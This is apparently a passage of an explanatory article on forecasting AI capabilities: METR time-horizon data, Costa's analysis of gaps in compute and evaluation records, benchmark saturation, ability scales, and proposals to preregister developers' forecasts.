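METR broadened its tests again in November 2026 to include tasks that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who extrapolated only the software results would have overestimated the models on this kind of work.

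### Seven systems with both kinds of data

To forecast abilities from scale, researchers need measurements of both for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems. Training compute was available for 43 and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both.

Open and closed systems lack different data. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. A curve fitted to the remaining seven would mostly describe older models whose compute outsiders happen to know, and could not separate the effect of compute from that of better data or training methods.

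Part of this pattern comes from Costa's selection. METR has tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but Costa used results from version 1.1 of the test and did not try to include every model, so his figures describe only his sample. His selection is a weaker explanation for the lack of compute figures for recent closed models, which reflects what developers choose to publish.

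Costa also found that 52 of the 71 main data points (73%) came from METR. These are probably the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 systems. Counting each system once lowers METR's share to 58%, which is still a heavy dependence on one organisation. An error in METR's tasks or methods could affect all of those results at once, so they don't confirm each other as separate tests would.

Costa compared seven systems that had results on both versions of METR's test and found that each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one (95% range 1.021 to 1.390). That difference alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which accounts for most of the change that METR reported. Joining old results to new ones without an adjustment would therefore make progress seem to accelerate when only the test had changed.

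### Why the target keeps moving

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open whether new methods will make emergent abilities easier to predict. Prediction is difficult partly because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, and forecasters can be right or wrong only about questions someone has asked. For example, none of the four benchmarks in the 2021 contest measured whether a model could attack a computer network. A good record on chosen benchmarks is therefore little evidence that forecasters can predict abilities nobody thought to include.

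Training methods also change. Minerva's extra maths training and OpenAI's use of RL for o3 each made recent trends a poor guide to the next result. Forecasters can widen their ranges to allow for such changes, but there have been too few to estimate how often they happen or how large they tend to be.

Scores also depend on tools and on how much computation a model uses during a test. The rules for Steinhardt's MATH forecasts did not allow calculators or programs, and the record in June 2023 was 69.6%. Two months later, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%. A forecast of "the best MATH score" that doesn't specify the tools is ambiguous by almost 15 points. Costa notes that testing models with a fixed computing budget can understate what they can do and change which model scores higher.

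Leading benchmarks also often become too easy within two years of release, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted most of the report, with human researchers directing and checking the work, but the RE-Bench result supports this claim because the best score passed that of a strong human solution in about a year. When a benchmark becomes too easy, forecasters have to switch to a new one, which has no long record to extrapolate.

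### Would the proposed remedies help?

Researchers could connect an old test to a new one by running the same models on both. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in slope between the two versions of METR's test would take about 31 shared models, and seven are available now. Choosing models from across the whole range of ability could reduce the number needed. METR says one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, so connecting tests this way is feasible for one test but would be a lot of work for dozens.

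The measured rate of progress can depend on how analysts express the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logarithmic-odds scale used in item response theory, the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98, so both tests showed almost the same rate of progress. With plain percentages, the slope was 1.31. Analysts would have to choose the scale before seeing the results, or they could pick the one that gives the trend they prefer.

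Disclosing compute would help more quickly. All 26 systems with a time horizon in Costa's sample are closed. If their developers published training compute, the number of systems with both a time horizon and a compute figure would rise from seven to 26. Testing the 35 open-weight systems on METR's tasks would add more, without developers' permission. But a single compute figure is no longer enough, so developers would have to report compute for pretraining and RL separately, along with the compute used during the test.

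Companies have reasons not to publish their data. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. Sharing data confidentially with an independent evaluator might be more realistic than publishing it, but outsiders could not then fully check the evaluator's forecasts.

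José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher on AI evaluation, has long argued for measuring general abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. He and his colleagues call their research programme "predictable AI" because they want people to know in advance which tasks a system will do well. They grade each question on general ability scales, according to how much reasoning, specialist knowledge or other abilities it requires. A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it begins to fail.

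Researchers can use an ability scale to grade questions that every model fails, because they judge each question by its content rather than by models' answers, which item response theory relies on. For example, a task might require level 5 in reasoning and level 3 in chemistry. If successive models have all exceeded level 3 in chemistry and have reached levels 2, 3 and 4 in reasoning, they lack only the required reasoning ability, and a forecaster might expect the next model to reach level 5 and begin succeeding.

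But the forecast still depends on grading the task correctly, on having a scale for every ability the task needs, and on the trend in reasoning continuing. SkillEval's named skills, which are a similar idea, did not predict results well on the unfamiliar IFEval benchmark. To show that ability scales can predict emergence, researchers would need to grade tasks that all current models fail, publish the order in which they expect models to master them, and wait for the results.

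Registering forecasts before training would make such tests more convincing. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-4's coding results. Costa recommends fixing the exact test, tools, computing budget, data and scoring rule in advance. The public can register predictions through surveys such as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but only developers know what they are about to train.

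A developer could deposit its forecasts with an independent body that keeps them sealed until the model's release. Twenty forecasts with 90% ranges would give a useful first check. If the ranges were sound and the results independent, five or more results would fall outside their ranges only about 4% of the time. But forecasts for related tasks tend to miss together, so the developer would need forecasts for several models before anyone could judge its method.

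Registering forecasts can't cover an ability that nobody has named. As a partial solution, outsiders could write a large set of varied tasks and keep them secret. The developer's current model would almost always fail some of these tasks. Before training a new model, the developer would forecast how many of those the new model would usually complete, without having to say which ones. The result would show whether the developer could predict how much surprise to expect from a new model.
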